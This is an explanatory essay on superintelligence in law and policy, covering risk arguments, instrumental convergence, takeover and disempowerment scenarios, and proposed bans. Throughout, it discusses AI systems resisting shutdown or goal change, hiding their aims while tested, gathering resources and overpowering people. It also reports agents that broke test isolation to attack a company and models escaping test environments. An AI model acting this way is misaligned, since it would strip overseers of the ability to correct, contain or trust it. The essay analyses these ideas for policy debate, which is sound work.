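# Superintelligence in policy and legal writing: how the idea is framed and what it implies for regulating advanced AI

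## What superintelligence means and how it reached policy and legal writing

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians and computer scientists began writing about the idea in the 1960s, but lawyers and economists paid it almost no attention for about four decades. Their interest grew slowly after 2004 and then quickly. By 2026, companies had used the word in their names and missions, members of the US Congress had used it in a bill, and the US executive branch had adopted a variant of it as an official term.

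### The terms

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses the word for an intellect whose mental performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in almost every field that matters. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 does not qualify, because it could do nothing else. A machine that did every professional's job only about as well as the professional would not qualify either. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and even whether it is a machine. Bostrom also considered enhanced human brains and very well organised groups of people. Writers on law and policy nearly always mean AI, and some of them write ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

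Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual or economically valuable tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term describes a model's rank rather than a fixed level of ability. A statute about frontier models therefore applies to products that companies sell today, while one about superintelligence applies to something nobody has built. The US executive branch adopted the capitalised term "Super Intelligence" in September 2026 as a label for all artificial intelligence, which is a separate usage.

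Writers do not always keep to these distinctions. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents (programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision) that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". This description omits the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition and is close to how OpenAI's charter defines AGI, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Much of what Kolt expects for contracts and courts would follow from AGI alone.

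The argument about danger uses a few more terms. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or society intend. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* described the danger to general readers as a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something people did not want, rather than one that turns evil. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. Existential risk, a concept Bostrom introduced, covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Bostrom (2009) wrote of events that would "completely and irreversibly" destroy that future.

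These ideas often appear together, but one can be true without the others. A misaligned system may be weak enough to switch off, and people could lose control gradually without an intelligence explosion.

### Good, Vinge and the first proposal to stop

The oldest part of this history is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) retells his argument that machines will become smart enough to make themselves smarter, the smarter machines will find further improvements, and human intelligence will soon be far behind. This works only if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the gains shrink each round, the process levels off. The mathematician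 and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and "the singularity" became its popular name.

Neither man was writing for legislators. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy made a policy proposal of sorts in *Wired*. He argued for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up the technologies that lead to machines they cannot control. Lawyers later treated this as the main position to argue against.

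### Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004)

Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* discussed events that threaten all or very large parts of the world's population. According to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, which reports on a talk he gave about the book, he wanted to move discussion of these events out of cinema lobbies and into Congress.

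Posner's book gives superintelligent machines little attention. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, reports that Posner quickly set them aside as a threat that would need decades of scientific advance, and concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, quotes him as saying that robots of more than human intelligence might arrive within decades, that people might turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and that a robot need not be conscious to be destructive. Posner's fear was partly that machines would become conscious and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species, whereas Bostrom's later argument does not depend on machines rebelling.

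Posner's tool was cost-benefit analysis, and Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, sets out the arithmetic. Studies of ordinary risks put the value of a life at about $7 million. Posner reasoned that people accept very small risks for next to nothing, so for the least likely catastrophes he used $50,000. He then doubled the world's population of six billion, as a crude allowance for future generations:

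12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

On that figure, removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is worth $600 million a year. Where nobody knew the probability, Posner worked backwards from current spending. The United States was spending roughly $2 billion a year against bioterrorism, and he put the cost of the worst attack at $1 quadrillion, which implies a probability of two in a million per year. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher should want to spend more. Parson rightly objects that the calculation can show that governments should do more, but not how much more or what they should do more of. Posner applied it to his four main risks, which did not include AI.

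Beyond spending, he proposed a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects and a federal board that would forbid research posing an "undue risk" to human survival, according to Slate's *Risky Business*. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, describes his remedy for scientific accidents as a federal cost-benefit analysis of each project. These proposals were not specific to AI, but Posner classed AI accidents with accelerator accidents and wrote of the whole class that slowing down technology "may therefore be the right response". The board he had in mind would presumably have had authority over AI laboratories. Stone adds that Posner offered his proposals for discussion, not immediate action, so he is only a tentative forerunner of those who would now restrict AI research.

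### McGinnis's *Accelerating AI* (2010)

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, took the opposite view. His paper *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) is about the prospect of machines that match and then surpass human thought. He called such machines "strong AI" and claimed only that they were plausible. He noted that AI "has not bulked large in legal scholarship" and gave one exception, a 1992 article on whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

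McGinnis opposed prohibition because he thought it could not be enforced. If the United States gave up AI alone, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to build it. A treaty would have to bind the same governments that had refused to give up nuclear weapons, and inspectors would find AI much harder to police than bombs because there are many ways to develop it and "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." He doubted that a state could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis answered that many would refuse, that governments would not let others keep it, and that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

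The premise that advanced AI could be built in a garage has held up least well, since companies now train frontier models in data centres that few organisations can afford. Parson judged it practicable to halt risky accelerator experiments because the facilities are so large and expensive that the public controls them. Frontier AI facilities are now also large and expensive, but private firms own them. McGinnis's point about rival states does not depend on the garage premise.

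He also thought the fear rested on a confusion. Animals put their own welfare first because evolution rewarded those that did. Engineers need not build AI by any such process, so he saw no reason to assume that it would want power or resist constraint. He allowed that developers might breed AI systems by having versions compete, or that a will to power might emerge unplanned. He thought indifference to human welfare was the likelier problem, but "much more easily cured", because programmers could make a system weigh human values. Much of his argument depends on this last claim, but he gave little support for it, and whether anyone can reliably make a system weigh human values is the alignment problem.

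McGinnis recommended public funding for "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He rejected detailed requirements because the government did not know what to require, and he doubted that a prize would work because nobody could define what would win it. He wanted panels of computer and cognitive scientists to choose among research projects, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine, and to fund those that advanced AI and its safeguards together. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He hoped that friendly systems with a head start could help contain less friendly ones and help governments judge the dangers of other new technologies.

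### Bostrom's book and the years after it

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The book had an unusually wide readership for a long and difficult work by a philosopher, and reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August. That month Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in March 2015 Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" the book. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

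The business press also reviewed the book. The *Financial Times* reviewer found the prose opaque in places but accepted that society should start thinking about the risk, and *The Economist* judged the book speculative and valuable. By January 2015 the World Economic Forum, which convenes executives and ministers at Davos, was covering the subject on its website. The Forum's *AI* (2015) reported that leading AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and much smarter machines within years or decades after that.

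Companies then began to name superintelligence as their goal. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion by February 2025 although it had no product. Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In June of that year Altman wrote of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". Such statements are commercial claims as well as forecasts, and they are not evidence that superintelligence is near, but they made the subject harder for lawmakers to dismiss as science fiction. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures, among them AI researchers, Nobel laureates and former national security officials, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt such work until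 the United States had a Cabinet-level department to oversee it.

### What each audience hears

Economists, lawyers and officials have met this idea in rather different versions.

Writers who address economists discuss how much the technology would add to output, who gains by building it, and who bears the losses if it goes wrong. The World Economic Forum column is typical in weighing "enormously higher productivity and standards of living" against possible catastrophe. This approach lets writers compare the risk with other risks, but it also tempts them to treat a permanent loss as one more large number, which is how Posner arrived at $600 trillion.

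Legal writing focuses on responsibility and legal order. Kolt describes a founder who has AI agents research a market, design a prototype and draft a pitch to investors without supervision. If an agent copies data in breach of a website's terms or inflates the revenue forecast, somebody may have a claim, but the agent is not a legal person and the founder did not direct the act. Kolt also considers agents that make contracts, bring lawsuits and help to write the law. The main concern is whether institutions that people built for people can keep their legitimacy, and extinction hardly comes up.

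Officials frame superintelligence in terms of security and rivalry, and ask what happens if another country develops it first. McGinnis's essay is an early example of this framing, though it appeared in a law review. He addressed his advice to the US government, counted military robots as an American advantage, and trusted the United States and other advanced industrial nations to handle the dangers better than their rivals would. Readers who accept this framing will find it very hard to defend restraint by one country alone, almost regardless of how large the risk is.

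### Capability in late 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than those that existed when Posner and McGinnis wrote. Early that year, Kolt pointed to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that independently carries out programming tasks firms usually give to skilled engineers. In August, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This is strong evidence of autonomy and coordination in one field, but Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly outperforming people in virtually all fields.

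## The risk argument and scenarios given to general readers

The case for expecting disaster from superintelligence is older than the Hugging Face attack and does not depend on any incident of that kind. It is a chain of reasoning about what a very capable system would do. General readers meet it in books, websites, opinion articles and invented histories of the near future, often with some of the links missing. In full, it has five premises:

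1. People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. Its goals may not be the ones people intended.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. A system far more capable than people would prevail in a conflict with them.

If all five are true, building superintelligence could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. In *The Problem*, a long introduction to the subject, MIRI goes further and says a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

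To be 90% confident in the conclusion of an argument with five premises, someone would need to be about 98% sure of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Giving each premise an 80% chance leads to only about 33%. A one-in-three chance of extinction would still justify drastic laws, so legislators can take the argument seriously without sharing MIRI's confidence.

### What the premises claim

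MIRI's main evidence that people can build superintelligence is that computers rarely stop at the human level once they reach it. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a computer far more easily than evolution could enlarge a head that has to fit through the birth canal. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times with a clear winner each time, and nobody can score a foreign policy that way.

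Estimates of when superintelligence could arrive have shortened considerably. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015), a summary for general readers, put it at least a few decades away. MIRI's researchers would now be moderately surprised if it took two decades. The risk argument's other premises matter only if people can build superintelligence at all.

The claim that a superintelligence will pursue goals depends partly on what "goal" means. In this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. MIRI argues that succeeding at long, complicated tasks means doing this, so a system that could run a research programme would have goals more or less by definition. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and adapts at once to any obstacle.

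The example of Stockfish also shows a gap in the argument. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, yet anyone can switch it off in the middle of a game, because its calculations cover only the chessboard. The danger arises only if a system has goals about the wider world and can work out that people might stop it. Whether developers will build such systems is an empirical question, but they have a commercial reason to, since customers want agents that finish long jobs. If developers do not build them, superintelligence would be a very powerful tool, and the danger would come from how people used it.

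The claim about unintended goals combines a conceptual thesis with an empirical one. The conceptual part is the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and Bostrom (2012) defends it in *The Superintelligent Will*. A common objection is that a truly wise being would not devote itself to something worthless. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that a being could have all of this yet lack some further faculty required for full rationality or moral understanding. This defence works, but it makes the thesis a modest claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not show how easily anyone could give a system a particular goal.

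The empirical part is about training, an automatic process that adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well. Developers do not write the model's goals into it directly, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who like sugar even when it harms them. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on the blog *Cold Takes*, describes a more mundane mechanism. Human raters are sometimes misinformed, so they mark down an accurate answer and reward a system that has deceived them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* adds that nobody can write down the goals of even one human being for a machine to copy.

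*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* describes a serious reply, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "practical" orthogonality thesis, which concerns the values likely to arise in systems that learn from human writing. Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care about something absurd. The disagreement is over how likely this is, and evidence from real models can bear on that question. McGinnis in effect rejected the premise that such values are likely when he called indifference to human welfare easily cured. If he was right, the rest of the argument becomes reassuring, since Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that a superintelligence with friendly goals would protect those goals too.

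### Instrumental convergence and the power to prevail

The premise about resources and shutdown is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom defined it in 2012 as the idea that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

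A system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would calculate fewer if someone shut it down or gave it a different goal, and more if it became cleverer, invented faster computers or acquired more electricity. Avoiding the first two and seeking the others would therefore serve its goal, even if it had no survival instinct. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for such aims and compares them to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge.

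Giving an AI a modest goal does not guarantee that it will use few resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has finished, there is a small chance that it made a mistake, so it keeps checking, and more resources would let it run more checks. If the agent gives up nothing it values by checking, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom also gives exceptions that shorter versions drop. Gathering resources may not benefit an agent that lacks efficient technology, or one among equally powerful rivals. An agent might even change its own goals so that others will trust it. The instrumental convergence thesis is therefore largely conceptual, and it establishes that a system would have reasons to gather resources and preserve its goals, which other reasons could outweigh. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review *Artificial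 Intelligence*, appropriately limit the claim, saying that dangerous power-seeking is likely "under certain assumptions". Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an acquisitive system might do better by trading with people than by destroying them. Without instrumental convergence, a misaligned system might do its job badly or do the wrong job, but it would have no general reason to resist correction.

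The last premise is that the more capable side wins. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so do about two centuries of research every week. MIRI argues that this nation would defeat modern armies for the same reason that modern armies would defeat medieval ones. It accepts that experiments take time however fast the scientists think, but says that good planners need fewer of them. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, compares the world to a large chessboard on which machines will eventually make better moves than people.

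Chess, however, gives both sides equal forces and complete information. A superintelligence would start with no army and would run on hardware in buildings that people own. There is little direct evidence on how far planning ability can make up for these disadvantages. If it is not enough to overcome them, a misaligned system might do great harm once, but people would be able to switch it off and write better rules. If it is enough, people get no second attempt, and lawmakers cannot learn from accidents as they usually do.

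### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of this argument is an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Bostrom used it twice in his 2003 paper. In a passage on motives, he wrote that a superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he described how well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the system's goals, leading it to convert first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

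An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips would acquire metal, energy and factories, because they yield more paperclips. People might switch it off or change its goal, and either would mean fewer paperclips, so it has reason to stop them. They also occupy land and use materials that could go into paperclips. The system does not hate people, and it need not misunderstand them. It might predict exactly how horrified its makers would be and carry on, because their horror has no bearing on its goal. The example shows that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, and that a goal that sounds harmless can be dangerous.

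Retellings often turn the example into a forecast. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* uses a browser game to explain the danger and describes Bostrom's system as "a relentlessly self-improving paperclip maker". Nobody expects the first superintelligence to come from a paperclip company, and the five premises don't depend on that, but readers can easily get the impression that this is the prediction. A thought experiment also cannot show that an outcome is likely, only that it is conceivable.

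Another common reading is that people must word their instructions carefully. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* reports that Yudkowsky, who also used the example early on, meant something else. In his version, people train a system towards one goal, but its internal processes settle on a different goal that looks arbitrary to humans. Specialists call this a failure of inner alignment, whereas giving the system the wrong goal is a failure of outer alignment. Bostrom's text fits the careful-wording reading fairly well, since he blamed a design mistake and warned readers to be careful what they wish for. The distinction matters to a regulator because an inspector could check instructions for errors, but a system with faultless instructions could still be dangerous if the problem arises in training.

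Retellings also tend to omit the conditions on Bostrom's reasoning and the policy he drew from it. He argued that a system would preserve its top goal if it had a clearly identified one, and recommended that programmers give it one. Modern language models have no line of code that states a top goal. The paperclip example by itself does not justify banning superintelligence or racing to build it. Bostrom thought somebody would build it sooner or later, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology, so he favoured building it "with great care, as soon as possible".

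### How an intelligence explosion would work

The five premises do not require an intelligence explosion, but one would give people much less warning. A simple numerical example shows when the process Good described would speed up and when it would fade.

Suppose AI systems do the research, each round doubles their speed, and the first round takes 12 months. How long the later rounds take depends on how much work each improvement needs compared with the last. The table shows each round's length in months.

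| Round | Each improvement needs the same work | Each needs twice the work | Each needs three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 12 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 12 | 60.75 |
| Total | 23.25 | 60 | 158.25 |

After five rounds the researchers are 32 times as fast in every case, but this takes less than two years in one case and more than 13 in another. If the work per round stays the same, the rounds shorten so quickly that the total never passes 24 months, however many there are. If the work doubles each round, speed doubles once a year, which is rapid growth but not an explosion. If the work triples, each round takes longer than the last. An explosion therefore requires difficulty to rise more slowly than research speed. If each gain made the next one easier, the rounds would shorten even faster.

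Some parts of research are also hard to speed up. If every round needs a three-month training run, no round can take less than three months, and the unlimited growth in the first case does not occur.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that techniques applied after the main training add roughly another threefold. Together these give growth of more than 30 times a year, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5%. These estimates are less certain than the multiplication suggests. The figure for later techniques is an informal estimate from Anthropic,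 and the range for recent growth in computation runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. Fast growth in inputs also does not show which column of the table is closest to the truth.

Their most useful point for lawmakers is that if only technology accelerates, legislatures will still work at their old pace but have far less time for each decision. They imagine the past century's events compressed into a decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A decade would still leave some time to legislate, but there would be none if the final step to superintelligence took only days, as Bostrom suggested in 2003 that it might.

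### Four scenarios

Writers have built quite different stories on this material, and they disagree about where the law could make a difference.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Speed | When law could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A misaligned superintelligence hides its aims and then overpowers people | Possibly months | Before anyone builds it |
| *AI 2027* | AI systems automate AI research while the United States and China race | Under three years to superintelligence | Before and during automated research |
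| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people until institutions no longer need them | Years or decades | At any stage, with shrinking public leverage |
| Rule by a small group | Those who control AI no longer need other people's work or consent | Probably years | Before control becomes concentrated |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI present the sudden version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and *The Problem* makes much the same case more briefly. This version needs strong forms of all five premises. It holds that a misaligned superintelligence has reason to behave well while people can still stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. It can also prepare many plans at once and needs only one to work. MIRI expects such a system to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things multiply and act quickly, and thinks that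 waste and heat from the system's building projects could make the earth uninhabitable within a few months. On this account, courts and emergency powers have no role once the system exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that governments will act in time. On their book's website, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. The weakest part of their scenario is how fast it unfolds. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of MIRI's *The problem* guessed that three years of work with near-human systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. Even if that guess is wrong, slower progress would give researchers and legislators more to learn from.

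*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story with specific dates. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI agents to build the next. China steals one of the models, and the rivalry makes both sides unwilling to slow down. In late 2027 researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's newest system is misaligned, the news leaks, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether the company should continue. In one ending OpenBrain continues, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down and builds an obedient superintelligence, which gives a very small group of people enormous power.

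The story supplies the institutions and the moment of decision that the abstract argument lacks. A law already in force could take that decision away from a committee under pressure from a rival. But the story describes only one possible event at each step, and every added detail makes it more vivid and less likely to come true as told. Some of its dates can now be checked against events. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the story, now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040.

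Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence over society without an AI takeover. Institutions serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. AI that fills these roles better and more cheaply gradually removes that need. A state that lives on revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. The changes reinforce one another because economic power brings political influence. Every step may be legal and profitable, and no AI system has to plan the result. Legislators could intervene at any stage, but no single alarming event would prompt them. How worrying the scenario is depends on whether voters would use their power while they still had it.

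Rule by a small group does not require misaligned AI, and a system that faithfully obeyed its owners would make such rule easier. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a superintelligence that served only its creators or whoever commissioned it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, develops the idea for economists and argues that AGI would be enough. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own lenient legal regime. The companies absorb much of the economy, join forces with the security services, and can punish a country or a competitor by withdrawing access to their AI. Once machines supply both labour and military force, the elite no longer has a reason to pay for public education or tolerate democracy.

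Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. The economic part depends on whether the leading companies can stop others from catching up. Legislators could act early with competition policy and political reform, although he says they have helped cause the problem by exempting AI companies from ordinary rules.

Readers who find a rogue machine implausible often dismiss the whole subject. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this is a mistake because the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people and the easier access to dangerous technologies. A policy that guards against one scenario can also make another more likely. For example, confining advanced AI to a few guarded sites would make a sudden takeover less likely, but it could make it easier for a small group to rule.

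### One policy article and the argument behind it

A busy legislator is more likely to read an opinion article than any of these works. A good example is *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition, and he set out the longer argument with Leahy, Alfour and colleagues in *The Compendium*. Compared with MIRI's text, his article gives most of its space to the danger and to enforcement, and moves quickly through the steps from a capable system to a hostile one.

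Miotti says that engineers grow AI systems from data and do not know how they work. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the models. MIRI makes this point too, but then spends several pages arguing that training will instil the wrong goals. Miotti moves almost directly from people's lack of understanding to their loss of control. He needs a further argument, since people safely use many things they do not understand, including some medicines.

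Miotti leaves out instrumental convergence. He writes that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives, but does not explain why those objectives would set them against people. He relies instead on warnings from Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists and company heads. He also quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model recently broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If accurate, this is alarming evidence of what a model can do, but it does not show what a model would do of its own accord.

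Miotti's article also leaves out the objections. It does not mention, for example, the suggestion that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with, which MIRI answers by noting that people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars. Miotti is more concrete than MIRI on enforcement, however. He names the few companies that design and make advanced chips and the one that builds the machines needed to make them, and he notes that satellites can see large data centres. He also admits that monitoring may become impossible if superintelligence comes to need far less hardware.

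These omissions affect the case for the policy, although an opinion article has to leave things out. Miotti argues for a treaty on the grounds that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. This holds only if nobody can make such a system obey. A government that believed its own engineers could do so would have a strong interest in building one first, and the article gives it very little reason to change its mind.

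## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Miotti's article is part of a campaign that moved from an open letter to draft legislation in less than a year. Its supporters include computer scientists, former security officials and politicians of the left and right. Some want a prohibition, which has no end date, and others want a moratorium, which lasts until stated conditions are met. The argument they share does not depend on being 90% confident of disaster, as MIRI is.

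### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of prohibition argue mainly that the harm would be irreversible. Governments learned from early air crashes how to make later aircraft safer, but they would have no such chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

Some people who build AI also support a ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not take the chance. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, is far more pessimistic and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Even someone who expects a good outcome can support a ban if a bad one would be permanent.

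Supporters also argue that developers should have to prove they can control a superintelligence before they build it, and that no developer can do so. A developer could not trust safety tests the way an aircraft maker trusts tests of a wing if a misaligned superintelligence would behave well during them. The sponsors of the American bill add that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already escaped their test environments. One objection is that nobody can prove any complicated technology safe in advance, so a legislature that applied this standard consistently would have banned many technologies. Supporters reply that other technologies do limited damage when they go wrong, but this reply depends on the premise that a superintelligence would prevail in a conflict with people.

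Finally, supporters say that a ban on one class of system would leave useful AI alone. Doctors could keep their diagnostic software and programmers their coding assistants. If this is right, a ban would sacrifice little, and a legislator could vote for it without believing that disaster is likely.

This last claim is hard to reconcile with the first. If superintelligence is too dangerous to build even once, a law that applies only to finished superintelligence comes too late. The law has to stop developers earlier, when their systems are not yet superintelligent and may be very useful. An earlier cutoff makes the ban safer but also blocks more systems that could be useful.

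### A statement and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the campaign's best-known document, the very short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

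The Statement calls for a "prohibition", but the ban would be a moratorium because it could be lifted once two conditions were met. Both conditions would need to be defined much more precisely before they could go into a statute. AI scientists disagree about almost everything concerning superintelligence, so a demanding reading of "broad scientific consensus" could keep the ban in force indefinitely. A government that wanted to lift it, however, could appoint a friendly panel and declare that consensus existed. The Statement also does not specify whether a poll, a referendum or an ordinary legislative vote would establish public buy-in. A petition can leave these questions open, and doing so probably helped this one attract its unusual mix of signatories.

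MIRI published a much more detailed proposal the following month, a draft international agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting the most dangerous AI development until it could go ahead safely. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than developers used for the leading models of 2023, and would monitor smaller runs down to 10²² operations. They would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into facilities that inspectors could watch. People could keep using existing AI models.

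A limit on computation does not stay effective for long by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and developers could build it without breaking the limit. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban follows from the argument, but it would require governments to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on and publish, in a field where, as McGinnis pointed out, nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

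### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text later that month. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff and called for the brakes.

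The bill's central provision would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. The ban would cover systems that surpass people in most fields and any that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also cover systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's description of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six characteristics include the ability to hack into computers and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and internal use would count as deployment. This would close an important gap, because a company could use AI to improve AI without selling the system to anyone.

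The bill would also halt work on advanced AI that has no precursor characteristic. Developers of models above a threshold of training compute could not train, modify or fine-tune them (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task), or release models they had not yet released. This pause, as the sponsors call it, has no fixed deadline and would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. It could last for years if Congress refused to fund the department or the Senate would not confirm its secretary. The ban on fine-tuning could also leave dangerous behaviour uncorrected in models that customers already have, because developers use fine-tuning to correct it.

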